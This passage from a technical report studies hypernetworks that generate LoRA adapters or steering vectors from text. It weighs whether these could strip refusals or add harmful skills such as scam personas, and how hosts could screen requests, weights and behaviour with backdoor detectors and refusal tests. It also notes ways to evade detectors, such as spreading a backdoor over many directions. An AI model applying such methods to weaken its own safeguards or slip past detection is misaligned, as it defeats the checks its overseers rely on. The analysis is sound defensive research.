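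In all three systems, the developers meta-trained with safety examples, and the generated weights then controlled refusals. This makes it more plausible that a generator meta-trained on the opposite examples could remove refusals. It is much weaker evidence about generators such as Text-to-LoRA and Doc-to-LoRA, whose developers didn't try to teach them about refusals.

### Steering vectors generated from text

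A steering vector is a list of numbers that software adds to a model's activations while it runs, to change its answers in a chosen way without changing its weights. Arditi and colleagues controlled refusal through a direction in the activations, so a hypernetwork that generates steering vectors from descriptions might be able to generate one that suppresses refusal.

In *HYPERSTEER*, Sun, Baskaran and colleagues (2025) built such a generator for two Gemma 2 models. They trained it on about 16,000 short steering instructions, such as to write in the syntax of a programming language. A judging model then scored each answer from 0 to 2 on how well it followed the user's request, how well it followed the steering instruction and how fluently it read. Failure on any one of the three makes the overall score low.

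| Method | 2-billion-parameter model, new instructions | 9-billion-parameter model, new instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction in the prompt | 0.762 | 1.091 |
| Generated vector | 0.608 | 0.934 |
| Generated vector, without access to the user's request | 0.373 | 0.633 |

The best version takes as input both the instruction and the base model's activations on the user's request, so it makes a new vector for each request. On instructions from its training set, it slightly outscored prompting (0.742 against 0.731 on the smaller model). On new instructions, it did worse than prompting, though its scores kept improving as Sun and colleagues added training instructions.

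These results suggest that a generator can turn a fairly wide range of descriptions into changes in behaviour, but that putting the same words in the prompt usually works better. Neither finding shows what would happen with refusals. A model may refuse a prompt that tells it to ignore its safety training, whereas a steering vector changes the activations directly and doesn't depend on the model following an instruction. Sun and colleagues did not report a test of this, but they warn that bad actors could use steering to get around a model's safety mechanisms, and they recommend audits and human oversight.

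Developers of adapter generators have not always discussed such risks. In the impact statement for Doc-to-LoRA, Charakorn and colleagues say there are many potential consequences for society, "none which we feel must be specifically highlighted here". This wording is common in machine-learning papers, so it isn't evidence that they looked for safety problems and found none.

### Whether refusal resembles a well-learned fact

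Cheng and colleagues studied generated adapters that contradict facts the base model had already learned. In one test, a document stated that the capital of the United Kingdom had moved from London to Birmingham. The adapter changed the layers that should affect the answer, but the model usually still answered London.

They describe the outcome as a contest between two quantities. One is the prior margin, which is how much higher the base model scores the old answer than the new one. The other is the adapter margin, which is how far the adapter shifts that difference towards the new answer. The new answer wins when

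adapter margin > prior margin

The inequality predicted the winner on all 194 questions. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because Cheng and colleagues calculated both margins from the same scores. When rearranged, the inequality is equivalent to the new answer now scoring higher than the old one.

Cheng and colleagues found better evidence by sorting the questions by how confidently the base model gave the old answer without an adapter. For Gemma 2B, the adapter succeeded on 68% of questions in the least confident quarter and 16% in the most confident. For Mistral-7B, it succeeded on 55% to 59% in the three less confident groups and 19% in the most confident group, which had only 16 questions. However, generated adapters succeeded on 92.8% of a separate set of 500 altered facts, even though these also contradicted the base model. Cheng and colleagues attribute this to the base model's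 low confidence in its original answers to those questions.

They attribute the failures to how the hypernetwork was trained. Its training documents were not chosen to contradict the base model, so it was not trained to make the stronger changes needed to override well-established facts. Ordinary fine-tuning measures the remaining error at each step and can keep adjusting the model until its answer changes, whereas the hypernetwork generates an adapter in one pass, without testing whether it works.

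Refusals could behave similarly, although Cheng and colleagues tested facts, not refusals. A well-trained model presumably assigns a very high probability to refusing an openly dangerous request and a lower one to refusing a borderline request. If refusals do behave like facts, generated adapters would mostly weaken refusals of borderline requests and leave the firmest refusals in place.

There are good reasons to doubt that refusals would withstand a generated adapter. Fine-tuning on a few examples can remove refusals that look firm. Many refusals also depend on a shared direction in the model's activations, so a small change in the right place could affect all of them at once, whereas an adapter has to override facts more or less one at a time.

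Even a strong prior might not offer much protection. Cheng and colleagues found that making the generated adapters stronger, without retraining the hypernetwork, raised Gemma's success on the best-established facts from 46.4% to 71.0%. Whoever runs an adapter controls its strength, so a model that still refuses with the adapter as generated might stop refusing with a stronger version.

Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Knowledge Interaction in Hypernetwork-based Continual Learning*, give another reason for caution. They used SHINE to test which source a model follows when its prompt, a generated adapter and its own knowledge conflict. On 3,268 questions that the base model, Qwen3-8B, could answer correctly by itself, the prompt contained one false answer and the adapter another. The model followed the prompt 57.1% of the time, the adapter 27.2% and its own knowledge 8.75%. It kept its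 original answer more often when it had been very confident, as Cheng and colleagues would predict. Because the prompt and the adapter both contradicted that answer, the 8.75% probably understates how often the model would keep it against an adapter alone.

When Zheng and colleagues swapped the two false answers in the same experiment, the model still mostly followed whichever one was in the prompt. If instructions behave like facts, a host's own safety prompt might often outweigh an adapter that conflicts with it. The prompt would be a poor defence on its own, though, because the model still followed the adapter more than a quarter of the time.

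Cheng and colleagues warn that their strengthening methods could let an attacker who chooses the document steer a model towards falsehoods more easily than with a prompt alone. Their results only partly support this comparison. On 130 of the harder questions, a prompt that told Gemma to trust the document produced the false answer 99.2% of the time, compared with 76.9% for their best adapter method. An adapter's main advantage for an attacker would be that it keeps working on later questions without the document in the prompt.

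### The missing experiment

The most useful test would be fairly simple. Researchers would use public generators to produce adapters from ordinary descriptions and documents, then measure how often the adapted models refuse a standard set of harmful requests. They would repeat the measurement on the base model with the same text in its prompt and no adapter. They would not need to meta-train a new generator, since Cheng et al. and Zheng et al. ran their experiments on existing ones.

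A few comparisons would separate the possible causes.

| Compare the generated adapter with | A higher harmful-compliance rate for the adapter would suggest |
|---|---|
| The base model alone | The text or the adapter weakens refusals |
| The same text in the prompt | Putting the text into weights does damage of its own |
| An adapter generated from a meaningless description | The content of the description matters |
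| An adapter trained on the same task in the usual way | Generation is riskier than fine-tuning |

Comparing the adapter with the prompt matters most for generators trained by context distillation, because it tests whether they preserve refusals as their objective implies. For Text-to-LoRA, comparing adapters generated from real and meaningless descriptions may be more informative. If both weakened refusals equally, the cause would be something the hypernetwork builds into every adapter, and better screening of descriptions wouldn't fix it.

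The test needs a base model that refuses harmful requests reliably. The two DeepSeek models in the Compliance2LoRA study gave unsafe answers to 29% and 20% of the harmful requests before anyone adapted them, which left fewer refusals for an adapter to remove. Researchers would also need to check that the adapted model could still do ordinary tasks. Recording the base model's confidence in each refusal would also test the analogy with facts.

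The test wouldn't have to be large. If a model complied with 5% of 300 harmful requests, the sampling uncertainty would be about 2.5 percentage points either way, so a rise to the 19–31% that Aliev and colleagues found after ordinary adapter training would be easy to see. In a larger test, adding descriptions would be more useful than adding requests, because a generator can produce any number of adapters and testing one reveals little about the generator.

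Tests with ordinary descriptions would show only whether refusals weaken by accident. Finding out whether someone could remove them on purpose would take a separate study, with descriptions written to remove them. The researchers would have to consider how much of their method to publish.

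## Harmful specialization and what generation saves

Besides removing refusals, an adapter could make a model better at a particular harmful task, such as running one kind of scam. A short description can probably give a model a new manner, or bring out a skill that the model or the hypernetwork already has, but it can't supply knowledge that both lack. Generating adapters saves very little for someone who needs only one, but it could save much more for someone who needs thousands of different ones.

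### Manner, skill and knowledge

A manner is a tone, a persona or a style of persuasion. It is probably the easiest thing for a description to supply, because language models were trained on the work of many kinds of writers and the description only has to identify one kind. The closest evidence is the HYPERSTEER experiment with generated steering vectors, but it didn't measure whether a generated persona would persuade anyone.

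Knowledge is the hardest kind of specialization to generate from a description. A twenty-word sentence can't contain the facts in a technical manual, so any facts in the resulting adapter would have to come from meta-training. Charakorn and colleagues found that Text-to-LoRA can't store a passage's contents effectively even when it receives the passage. Doc-to-LoRA can, but the user must already have the document and could usually get better answers by putting it in the prompt. The adapter mainly saves memory. With a 128,000-token text in its prompt, the base model needed more than 12 GB of extra memory to answer a question, compared with less than 50 MB when the text was in an adapter.

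Skills fall in between. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Semantic-Guided LoRA Parameters Generation*, describe a system that shows where a generated skill can come from. They first train a library of adapters on known tasks, each of which involves matching images with captions for one category, such as a kind of bird or flower. For a new category, the system compares the description with those of the known tasks, picks the k closest and mixes their adapters:

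μ* = α₁μ₁ + … + α_kμ_k

Each μ is the average adapter for one known task. The weights α add up to one and are larger for tasks with more similar descriptions. A second network then generates the new adapter, using the mixture as a guide. Li and colleagues report results comparable to ordinary LoRA training. They compare the method to a person who knows two breeds of cat and can recognize a third from a written description. The comparison also shows the method's limits, since knowing cats wouldn't help much with identifying aircraft.

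A small adapter can hold a skill. *Writing Weights or Training Them?* (2026) trained adapters for two spatial reasoning tasks on a small model that weight-space programming had already edited. The adapters scored close to perfect even at rank 1, the smallest possible, but only when the training examples included the intermediate steps of the solution. One task's training set had 2,048 such examples. A sentence that names a task doesn't contain those steps, so a hypernetwork would have to learn them, or something close to them, during meta-training.

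### How far a description goes on new tasks

Huang, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *LoRAGen*, tested this directly. Their generator also learns from a library of trained adapters. One network learns to compress each adapter into a short code and rebuild the adapter from it. A diffusion model, the kind of network behind many image generators, then learns to turn random noise and a task description into a suitable code.

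The table gives average accuracy on six language tasks with FLAN-T5-large, a small, older model. Two of the averages are calculated from the scores that Huang and colleagues report for each task.

| FLAN-T5-large with | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| No adapter | 34.7% |
| Text-to-LoRA, tasks not in its library | 35.2% |
| LoRAGen, tasks not in its library | 40.2% |
| LoRAGen, tasks in its library | 95.8% |
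| A separate trained adapter for each task | 96.0% |

The description was enough to recover almost all the benefit of training when the library included the task. For tasks outside the library, LoRAGen gained 5.5 points over the base model, about 9% of what training gained. It had learned from 136 other tasks with 20 descriptions each, so too little training on descriptions is unlikely to fully explain the small gain.

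These figures may understate what other generators can do. Huang and colleagues say the version of Text-to-LoRA they compared reconstructs existing adapters, and this kind performs worse on new tasks. LoRAGen also learns from existing adapters.

It does so in a way that qualifies Sakana AI's finding that similar descriptions don't go with similar adapter weights. Huang and colleagues got the same result when they compared the matrices A and B, but found a clear positive correlation when they compared the product BA. Many different pairs of matrices have the same product, because for any invertible matrix R,

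(BR)(R⁻¹A) = BA

Two adapters can therefore look unrelated and still do the same thing. Training LoRAGen to match the product raised its accuracy on new tasks from 36.6% to 40.2%. The correlation also makes it more plausible that someone could recognize an adapter's purpose from its weights if they compare the products.

In Program-as-Weights, Zhang and colleagues compared generating a separate adapter for each description with two alternatives that used the same 0.6-billion-parameter model, data and training budget. The generated adapters scored 73.8%, compared with 52.1% for a single adapter trained on all the tasks and 58.4% for training all of the model's weights. This gain of at least 15 points is much larger than the 1.4 points that Text-to-LoRA gained over a single shared adapter, perhaps because the tasks were more varied. The test descriptions were new, but they came from the same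 800 or so task categories as the training data.

A generator trained on harmless tasks would therefore probably be poor at a specialized harmful skill unlike anything in its training. But many harmful projects depend on ordinary skills that a harmless training set would cover, such as writing a friendly message, translating it and sorting the replies.

### Which harms need an adapter

Even where a generated adapter could help, a prompt might do the same job. The table lists plausible misuses in general terms. These are inferences from what the systems can do, and none of the studies tested them.

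| Possible misuse | What the model would need | Would a prompt be enough? |
|---|---|---|
| Many scam or propaganda personas | Manner | Usually, if the model doesn't refuse |
| A different approach for each target | Manner and some facts about the target | Usually, since a short profile fits in a prompt |
| Sorting or rewriting large amounts of text on cheap hardware | A narrow skill | For a larger model, yes; for a very small one, often not |
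| Technical help beyond what the model knows | Knowledge | Only if the user has the missing information, and the same is true of an adapter |

Personas are the example people are most likely to think of, and prompts work best for them. A model might refuse to play a scammer, but someone with an uncensored copy of an open-weight model doesn't face that obstacle and can describe each persona in a prompt.

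Serving software can switch adapters for each target within milliseconds, but the sender must still collect information about the recipient, which is most of what makes a message personal. An adapter might keep a persona more consistent through a long conversation. Wen and colleagues' agents seemed to follow feedback better when it was in their weights, but whether the same is true of personas is unknown.

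The case for needing an adapter is strongest for narrow skills on very small models. On descriptions that members of the public submitted to Program-as-Weights, the 0.6-billion-parameter model gave exactly the expected answer 32.3% of the time with a prompt and 50.7% with a generated adapter. Prompted models with 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters scored 46.6%, 48.5% and 52.0%, so the adapter let the small model do about as well as one more than ten times its size. Each compressed adapter takes 23 MB, and the system produces about 30 tokens per second on a laptop.

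The adapter would lower the running costs of an operation that processes millions of messages, but it wouldn't make anything new possible, because many people can also run an 8-billion-parameter model at home.

Zhang and colleagues concluded that the risk of misuse was limited because their model is small and each adapter does one narrow job. They put no restrictions on who can download the system. This seems reasonable for a model with 0.6 billion parameters, but their argument about size won't hold for generators built for much larger models, such as the one Devine and colleagues made for DeepSeek v4 Flash.

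### When generation pays for itself

Generating an adapter is much faster than training one. Charakorn and colleagues timed several ways of putting a long document into a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model, using the 2WikiMultihopQA benchmark and the same kind of GPU for each.

| Method | Time per document | Extra memory during the update | Score relative to having the text in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
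| Doc-to-LoRA, all layers at once | 0.21 s | 11.5 GB | 86% |
| Doc-to-LoRA, one layer at a time | 0.55 s | 3.8 GB | 84% |
| Distillation on the test question itself | 40.2 s | 7.8 GB | 90% |
| Distillation on 5 generated questions | 72.5 s | 79.4 GB | 70% |
| Distillation on 25 generated questions | 465.5 s | 59.9 GB | 75% |

The 40-second method isn't a realistic alternative, because it trains on the exact question the model will later have to answer, but it does give a lower limit on training time. Ordinary distillation improves only slowly as practice questions are added. On 100 examples from SQuAD, distillation with 100 generated questions took over ten minutes per passage and reached 65% of the score the model gets with the passage in its prompt, while Doc-to-LoRA reached 87% in under a tenth of a second.

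This speed comes at the price of meta-training. A simple model can show how many adapters someone must make before the total cost is lower. Let N be the number of adapters, c_data the cost of preparing the data for one adapter, c_train the cost of training it, c_gen the cost of generating one instead, and C_meta the one-time cost of meta-training. Then

cost of training = N(c_data + c_train)

cost of generation = C_meta + N·c_gen

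The two are equal when

N* = C_meta / (c_data + c_train − c_gen)

Doc-to-LoRA's meta-training took about five days on eight H200 GPUs, which is 960 GPU-hours or 3,456,000 GPU-seconds. The time for distillation on generated questions already includes writing the questions, so it covers both c_data and c_train. Using the times in the table:

| Alternative to generation | GPU time saved per adapter | Adapters needed to break even |
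|---|---|---|
| Distillation on 25 generated questions | 465.2 s | about 7,400 |
| Distillation on 5 generated questions | 72.3 s | about 47,800 |
| Distillation on the test question itself | 40.0 s | about 86,500 |

The true numbers are higher, because the 960 hours don't include preparing the meta-training data. The calculation also treats the adapters as equally good. On this benchmark, Doc-to-LoRA did better than the two realistic alternatives, but on MultiFieldQA it scored slightly lower than distillation on 25 questions.

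At an assumed price of $3 per GPU-hour, meta-training would cost about $2,900. An adapter that took 465 seconds to train would cost 39 cents, and a hundred of them would cost about $39. Time might matter more than money. Making 1,000 adapters one after another on a single GPU would take more than five days by distillation and less than four minutes by generation.

For removing refusals, N is one for each base model, since everyone can use the same edited copy. N would have to be thousands of times larger to justify meta-training a hypernetwork. Generation could be worthwhile only for someone who needs a great many different specializations.

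N also counts distinct behaviours, not victims. A fraud operation that used ten personas on 100,000 people would need only ten adapters, because each person's details could go in the prompt. It would reach the break-even point only if it needed thousands of behaviours that a prompt couldn't produce. That seems unlikely for a manner and somewhat more plausible for narrow skills on small models.

Other generators take less compute to build. Program-as-Weights took about 72 hours on three GPUs, or 216 GPU-hours. LoRAGen trained in less than a day on one A40, an older and slower GPU, and generates an adapter for the Gemma model in about 0.6 seconds. If each LoRAGen adapter saved a minute of training, the generator would make up for its own training time after fewer than 1,500 adapters. But somebody has to train the library of adapters first, and a generator that provides only 9% of the benefit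 on new tasks doesn't really replace training.

An operation that wanted to keep up with the best open-weight models would also have to make all those adapters again for each new base model.

### Costs that GPU time leaves out

The financial cost of training is a small part of its inconvenience. The person also has to find or write examples, set up the training and notice when it has gone wrong. A text-to-adapter system removes most of this work, which is the main reason to think it could help people who couldn't have specialized a model before.

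Automated training now removes much of the same work. *Compile by Training* (Deng, Nie and Shieber, 2026) describes a system in which the user types a description, other language models write examples, and software trains a small adapter on them, all in roughly a minute. The system scored 83.6% on a set of tasks for which Program-as-Weights had produced no exactly correct answers. The 83.6% counts any answer with the right meaning, which is more lenient than requiring an exact match, but a gap this large must be mostly real.

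Deng and colleagues also run the system as a public service, so a user doesn't need to know how to train a model. The system refines an adapter that the Program-as-Weights generator has already produced. A user willing to wait a minute would save little effort by using fast generation alone, and would lose accuracy.

To train a harmful adapter automatically, another model has to write the harmful examples. A commercial model might refuse, and its provider might notice the requests. An uncensored model would avoid both problems but may write worse examples. With a generator, nobody has to create harmful examples for the new adapter, so this safeguard disappears. But the generator avoids this work only if it can produce the harmful behaviour without such examples in its meta-training, which nobody has shown.

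Fine-tuning through an API also leaves a dataset with the provider, whereas training a model or running a generator on one's own computer leaves no such record. A hosted generator receives each user's description. The Program-as-Weights demonstration, for example, had received 5,287 submissions by the time of one evaluation, and 3,596 of these were public. Generation therefore hides the most from outsiders when someone runs a generator on their own computer instead of using a fine-tuning API, though they also give up the provider's more capable model.

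Generating adapters adds the task of finding out which ones work. Zhang and colleagues checked the answer to one test input for each of 100 descriptions that users had submitted, and judged 65 of the answers correct. A person who generated 10,000 adapters might have thousands that failed, and testing them could take far longer than making them. A high failure rate would be a problem for anyone who needed reliable technical work, though it might not matter to a spammer.

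### When somebody else has paid for the generator

The break-even calculation assumes that the person making the adapters also does all of the meta-training. Someone who downloads a trained generator does none, so C_meta is zero. N* is then zero too, and generation saves resources from the first adapter. Sakana AI and Zhang and colleagues have both released trained generators, so this is already the case for some small models.

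This objection is correct, so N* is a better guide to who would build a generator than to who would use one. Users would still save only a modest amount of money. At 465 seconds per adapter and the same assumed price, a free generator would save about 39 cents on one adapter and $3,900 on 10,000. An organized criminal group could afford to spend that much on training. The time and effort saved would probably matter more, especially to people working alone.

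LoRAGen's results on new tasks suggest that describing a harmful skill isn't enough to extend a free generator beyond what its developers trained it to do. Users would have to meta-train it further, which would bring back part of the cost and require the harmful examples they had hoped to avoid.

The objection is most serious if somebody deliberately meta-trains a generator on many harmful tasks and publishes it. That person would pay a few thousand dollars for computing, plus the cost of the data, and anyone else could then get any of a range of harmful specializations by typing a sentence. An investigator can try to identify the purpose of a single harmful adapter, but a generator like this could produce more adapters than anyone could list or test. No such release appears in the research literature.

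Even then, a malicious generator should be compared with an uncensored model and a good prompt, which anyone can already use for most personas and everyday skills. The generator would add the most where prompts fail, mainly by making small, cheap models good at narrow jobs. The harm it could do would depend much more on its meta-training data and the capability of its base model than on its ability to make each adapter in a fraction of a second.

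## Screening requests, adapters and behaviour

A host can check for a harmful adapter when someone requests it, after it is generated but before it is loaded, and when the adapted model responds. Because the adapter is generated from a text description, the host has no training data to inspect. Generation is also so fast that any test longer than about a second becomes the slowest step. But a host with its own generator can make as many harmless adapters as it wants for comparison, and can regenerate any adapter from its description.

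### What a request reveals

A host that runs a generator can read each description, reject some and log the rest, but these checks don't apply to someone who runs a generator at home.

Even a host can learn little from a short description about how an adapter will be used. A charity and a romance scammer might both ask for an adapter that writes warm, persistent messages that get people to reply. A filter can catch requests that state a harmful purpose, but the person asking has no reason to state it. Screening the input was already an incomplete check for fine-tuning providers, who have a whole dataset to examine, because even harmless datasets have weakened models' refusals.

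The description also doesn't determine everything in the adapter. If a hypernetwork's developer had trained it to generate a harmful adapter from an innocent phrase, a reviewer would see only the innocent phrase.

A request can lower safety by leaving out a policy. In Pathmanathan and Huang's system, an operator masks a safety policy by changing a one to a zero, so a request that lowers safety can differ from a safe one by a single digit and contain no harmful words for a filter to find. A host could make some policies compulsory and reject any request that omits them.

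Documents give a reviewer more to read, but harmful text is also easier to hide in them. A hundred-page manual might contain one paragraph of instructions that the user never noticed. In systems that update an agent after each failure, the text includes whatever the agent read during the task. The host would have to screen all of this text, not just what the customer typed, for every new adapter.

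Logs may be more useful than filters. One request for a friendly persona means little, but a thousand slightly different ones from the same account might justify a review. If the host records the full text of each request, the generator's version and the settings, it can recreate an adapter later and test it. When the host finds a harmful adapter, it can search the log for similar requests. This logging requires keeping customers' documents, some of which will be confidential.

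### Reading an adapter's weights

A host that accepts finished files may not see the text that produced them, only the weights and whatever description the uploader attached. Qiu, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Undisclosed Concepts in LoRA Adapters for Diffusion-Based AIGC Models*, point out that sites for sharing image adapters rely heavily on such descriptions, tags and sample pictures, all of which can be misleading. Researchers have therefore tried to identify harmful adapters from their weights.

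Most of these detectors start by splitting the adapter's change to a matrix into separate parts:

BA = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + … + σ_r u_r v_rᵀ

Each v is a direction in the layer's input that the adapter responds to, and the matching u is the direction it adds to the output. The singular value σ gives the strength of that part, and σ₁ is the largest by convention.

Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues (2026), in *Weight space Detection of Backdoors in LoRA Adapters*, reasoned that a backdoor is a very simple rule, since one trigger leads to one response. It should therefore put an unusual share of the adapter's strength into one part. They measure this with

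share = σ₁ / (σ₁ + … + σ_r)

and with the entropy, which is high when the strength is spread evenly:

H = −(p₁ log p₁ + … + p_r log p_r), where p_k = σ_k / (σ₁ + … + σ_r)

A rank-4 adapter with singular values 5, 5, 5 and 5 has a share of 0.25 and an entropy of 1.39. Another with values 17, 1, 1 and 1 has the same total but a share of 0.85 and an entropy of 0.59, so it would look more suspicious. The detector also uses the overall size of the change, the size of σ₁, and kurtosis, which measures how much the change is concentrated in a few extreme numbers. It compares each statistic with its usual value in clean adapters and combines the results into one score.

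The researchers built 400 clean and 100 poisoned adapters for a 3-billion-parameter Llama model and reported 97% accuracy with under 2% false positives. The final test used 50 adapters of each kind, and the detector classified 49 clean and 48 poisoned ones correctly. The false-positive figure therefore comes from one mistake in 50, so the true rate could be anywhere from under 1% to about 10%. An expanded version of the study reports perfect separation on Llama, Qwen and Gemma models, but the detector needs calibration on a labelled set of adapters for each new model family.

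*PEFTGuard* (Sun, Cong and colleagues, 2024) trained a neural network to classify adapters from their weights, instead of choosing statistics by hand. Its benchmark contains 13,300 adapters across several kinds of attack, adapter and base model. The detector was close to 100% accurate in most cases, including on attacks, adapter types and ranks not seen in training. It also remained accurate when the researchers altered the weights to fool it. This is the best evidence that a weight-based detector can classify unfamiliar adapters, but all of those adapters came from training runs.

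Both detectors look for backdoors, but a generated adapter might make a model refuse less often without any trigger. *Spectral Geometry of LoRA Adapters Encodes Training Objective and Predicts Harmful Compliance* (Paul, 2026) examines a case closer to this one, using 38 adapters built for another 3-billion-parameter Llama model. Paul trained some on good answers and used preference training to make others favour the harmful or unhelpful answer in each pair. A classifier that used the adapters' singular values and directions separated healthy adapters from altered ones without error, although the test set contained only 11 adapters.

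Paul then gave the adapted models 330 harmful requests. Models with adapters trained towards harmful answers complied with 26.6% of them on average, compared with 11.2% for models with healthy adapters. Across 24 adapters, the rank correlation between the classifier's score and harmful compliance was 0.72, where 1 would mean identical rankings. Most of this correlation reflects the gap between healthy and altered adapters, because nearly all the scores were close to 0 or 1. The classifier also flagged adapters trained to be unhelpful, although models with these adapters complied with only 15.3% of harmful requests, so a flag doesn't always mean that refusals have weakened much.

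These detectors depend on careful calibration. Lelle found a single weight statistic that perfectly separated poisoned from clean adapters on a 1.5-billion-parameter model, but its AUC fell to 0.65 on a 7-billion-parameter model from the same family. AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen poisoned adapter scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one, so 0.5 is guessing. A threshold set for rank-16 adapters also failed at other ranks, catching no poisoned adapters at rank 8 and flagging every clean adapter at rank 32. A host can read the rank from the adapter's settings and choose a matching threshold, but it needs reference adapters of each kind.

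A more flexible approach is to have a language model compare an adapter's effects with what somebody asked for. Bulut (2026), in *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?*, wrote a script that turns a weight change into a one-page list of the words it affects most. GPT-6 Astra read this page along with a brief of a few sentences describing what the update was meant to do. In 47 models, fine-tuning had planted a backdoor that made generated code send web requests to the wrong address. Astra flagged 40 of these models and 7 of 320 clean ones. When the brief permitted the new address, Astra flagged only 1 of the 47, so it was judging the change against the request and not just reacting to an odd word.

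The same method found none of the 48 backdoors in LoRA adapters. These adapters changed only attention matrices, so the more informative half of the page, which covers a different part of the model, was empty. Astra flagged 41 of the 48 adapters when it was given a page based on running the model. To produce this page, the script fed six ordinary tasks and their correct answers to the model with and without the update, 12 passes in all, and listed words that the update had made more likely. None of the six tasks contained the trigger, so the backdoor must have shifted the model's probabilities slightly even on ordinary inputs.

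### What a 2% error rate means

Most adapters that a host sees will presumably be harmless, so even a small error rate can produce far more false alarms than true ones. Suppose 1 adapter in 1,000 is bad and the detector performs as it did in Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues' test. Out of 100,000 adapters, it would catch 96 of the 100 bad ones and wrongly flag 1,998 (2%) of the 99,900 clean ones, which is about 21 false alarms for each true one.

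In general, if b is the share of adapters that are bad, and TPR and FPR are the detector's true-positive and false-positive rates, then

false alarms per true alarm = FPR × (1 − b) / (TPR × b)

The table applies this with a TPR of 96%. Its last row uses a figure from an earlier study, cited by Qiu and colleagues, in which 15.27% of 221,304 files on the image-model site CivitAI were flagged as targeting real people. Those files pose a different problem from backdoors, but the figure shows that unwanted adapters are not always rare.

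| Share of adapters that are bad | False-positive rate | False alarms per true alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 10% | 104 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2% | 21 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.1% | 1 |
| 1 in 100 | 2% | 2 |
| 15.27% | 2% | 0.1 |

Nobody knows what share of language-model adapters, generated or trained, are harmful. If it is near 1 in 1,000, a host that blocked every flagged adapter would mostly block innocent customers. It would make more sense to run a slower test on flagged adapters, since a detector that passes 98% of adapters cuts the number of slow tests about fiftyfold compared with testing every adapter.

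That only works if the detector passes most clean files. Tanveer (2026), in *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs*, tested a scanner on 22 complete models. It labelled four of the five backdoored models "backdoored" and the fifth "suspicious", but it also labelled all 17 clean models "suspicious". An operator who acted only on the stronger label would catch four of the five with no false alarms, though 17 clean models are too few to establish a low false-alarm rate. Acting on both labels would mean sending every model for further tests.

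### Do detectors work on generated adapters?

No published study appears to have tried any of these detectors on adapters that a hypernetwork generated from text. The nearest evidence is discouraging, and comes from adapters that Paul also built without training, by calculating a change in behaviour directly and writing it into the matrices. Some of them targeted refusals. The classifier gave every one of these a healthier score than every adapter from preference training (an AUC of 0.00), so it had learned to recognise harmful preference training rather than harm in general.

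Paul's calculated adapters damaged the model so badly that it produced no coherent text, which might explain their odd scores. They also differ from generated adapters, which come from a hypernetwork that learned from data. The result shows that a detector can fail completely on adapters made in an unfamiliar way, but generated adapters might not be unfamiliar in the same sense.

The designs make some mismatches easy to predict. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues' original detector adds up the changes to four attention matrices in one layer, whereas Doc-to-LoRA changes one matrix per layer, so at least three of the four changes would be missing. Doc-to-LoRA's adapters also gain rank as the document gets longer. The maximum entropy is 2.08 at rank 8 but 3.47 at rank 32, the rank for a document in four chunks. A detector that flags low entropy might therefore respond to a document's length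 instead of its content.

A host with its own generator can calibrate a detector much more easily than a sharing site can. It could make 3,000 adapters from harmless descriptions in 25 minutes, at half a second each. If a detector flagged none of them, the host could be about 95% confident that the false-positive rate on similar adapters was below 0.1%, the rate at which, in the table, false alarms roughly equal true ones. A test with 50 clean adapters is far too small to establish a rate that low.

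If the generator slightly weakened refusals in every adapter it made, these reference adapters would have the same fault, and the detector would learn to treat it as normal. The host would therefore need to test the behaviour of at least some reference adapters first. It would also need a set of harmful generated adapters to measure how many the detector catches, and nobody has published one.

Bulut's method suits generated adapters because the description that produced an adapter can serve as the brief. Uploaders to a sharing site can lie about what a file does, but a host that generates an adapter knows what description it used. The comparison would be most useful for narrow requests. An adapter for sorting invoices should not change web addresses, whereas a request for "a more persuasive assistant" could cover almost any change in tone.

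Attackers who know how a weight-based detector works may try to evade it. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues note that an attacker could spread a backdoor over more directions to avoid an obvious peak. PEFTGuard's robustness tests are encouraging on this point. With generated adapters, someone who can only type descriptions has little control over the weights, so a malicious developer of the hypernetwork would be the more capable attacker.

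### Testing refusals before loading

The most direct check is to add the adapter to the base model, send the combined model harmful requests and count the refusals. This works however the adapter was made, and it measures the behaviour that matters. Lelle's behavioural test for backdoors worked on the larger model without retuning, unlike the weight statistic.

Time is the main difficulty. Suppose a host uses 330 requests, as Paul did, and stops each answer after 100 tokens. At an assumed 3,000 tokens per second, the test takes 11 seconds, about twenty times as long as Doc-to-LoRA needs to generate an adapter even in its slower mode. A judging model then needs more time to assess the answers. This delay is trivial for an adapter that thousands of people will use, but if an agent gets a new adapter after every failed attempt, testing would take up most of the computing time and remove the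 main advantage of generating adapters.

A much shorter test can still catch adapters that remove most refusals, but it will often miss those that only weaken them. Suppose a base model complies with 5% of harmful requests, and a host sends each new adapter 10 such requests and rejects it if it complies with 4 or more. If the answers are independent, an adapter that leaves the base rate unchanged fails about once in 1,000 tests, and one that raises compliance to 80% fails 99.9% of the time. But an adapter that raises compliance to 25%, which is in the range that ordinary fine-tuning on harmless data has produced, passes 78% of the time.

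A host may be able to screen an adapter without generating answers. Bulut's comparison generates no text and uses probabilities from single passes through the model. A host could similarly measure how likely the adapted model is to begin a refusal on a fixed list of harmful requests, and compare that with stored figures for the base model. Nobody appears to have tested this on generated adapters. It would also miss a model that opens with a refusal and then helps anyway, which Paul observed in the adapter with the most harmful training.

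The host should check that the adapted model still writes sensible text. An automatic safety judge labelled 99.4% of the answers from Paul's broken adapters unsafe, although the answers consisted of repeated words. GPT-4o judged none of 300 such answers harmful.

Sampling reduces the cost by testing only some adapters. If a host tests a random 2%, a single harmful adapter has a 98% chance of getting through. Somebody who makes many is in a different position, because the chance that the host tests at least one of n harmful adapters is

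1 − (1 − s)ⁿ

where s is the share it tests. With s at 2% and n at 100, this is about 87%. Generation saves the most for people who want adapters by the thousand, and these are also the people whom sampling is most likely to expose, unless they spread their requests over many accounts. Random tests also tell the host how often its generator produces bad adapters, which is the missing number in the base-rate calculation.

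The same text, generator and settings should give the same adapter, so the host can cache the test result instead of repeating the test. This helps with popular descriptions but not with private documents or feedback to agents, which are nearly always new. A cached result is valid only for an exact match, since a small change in wording can produce a different adapter.

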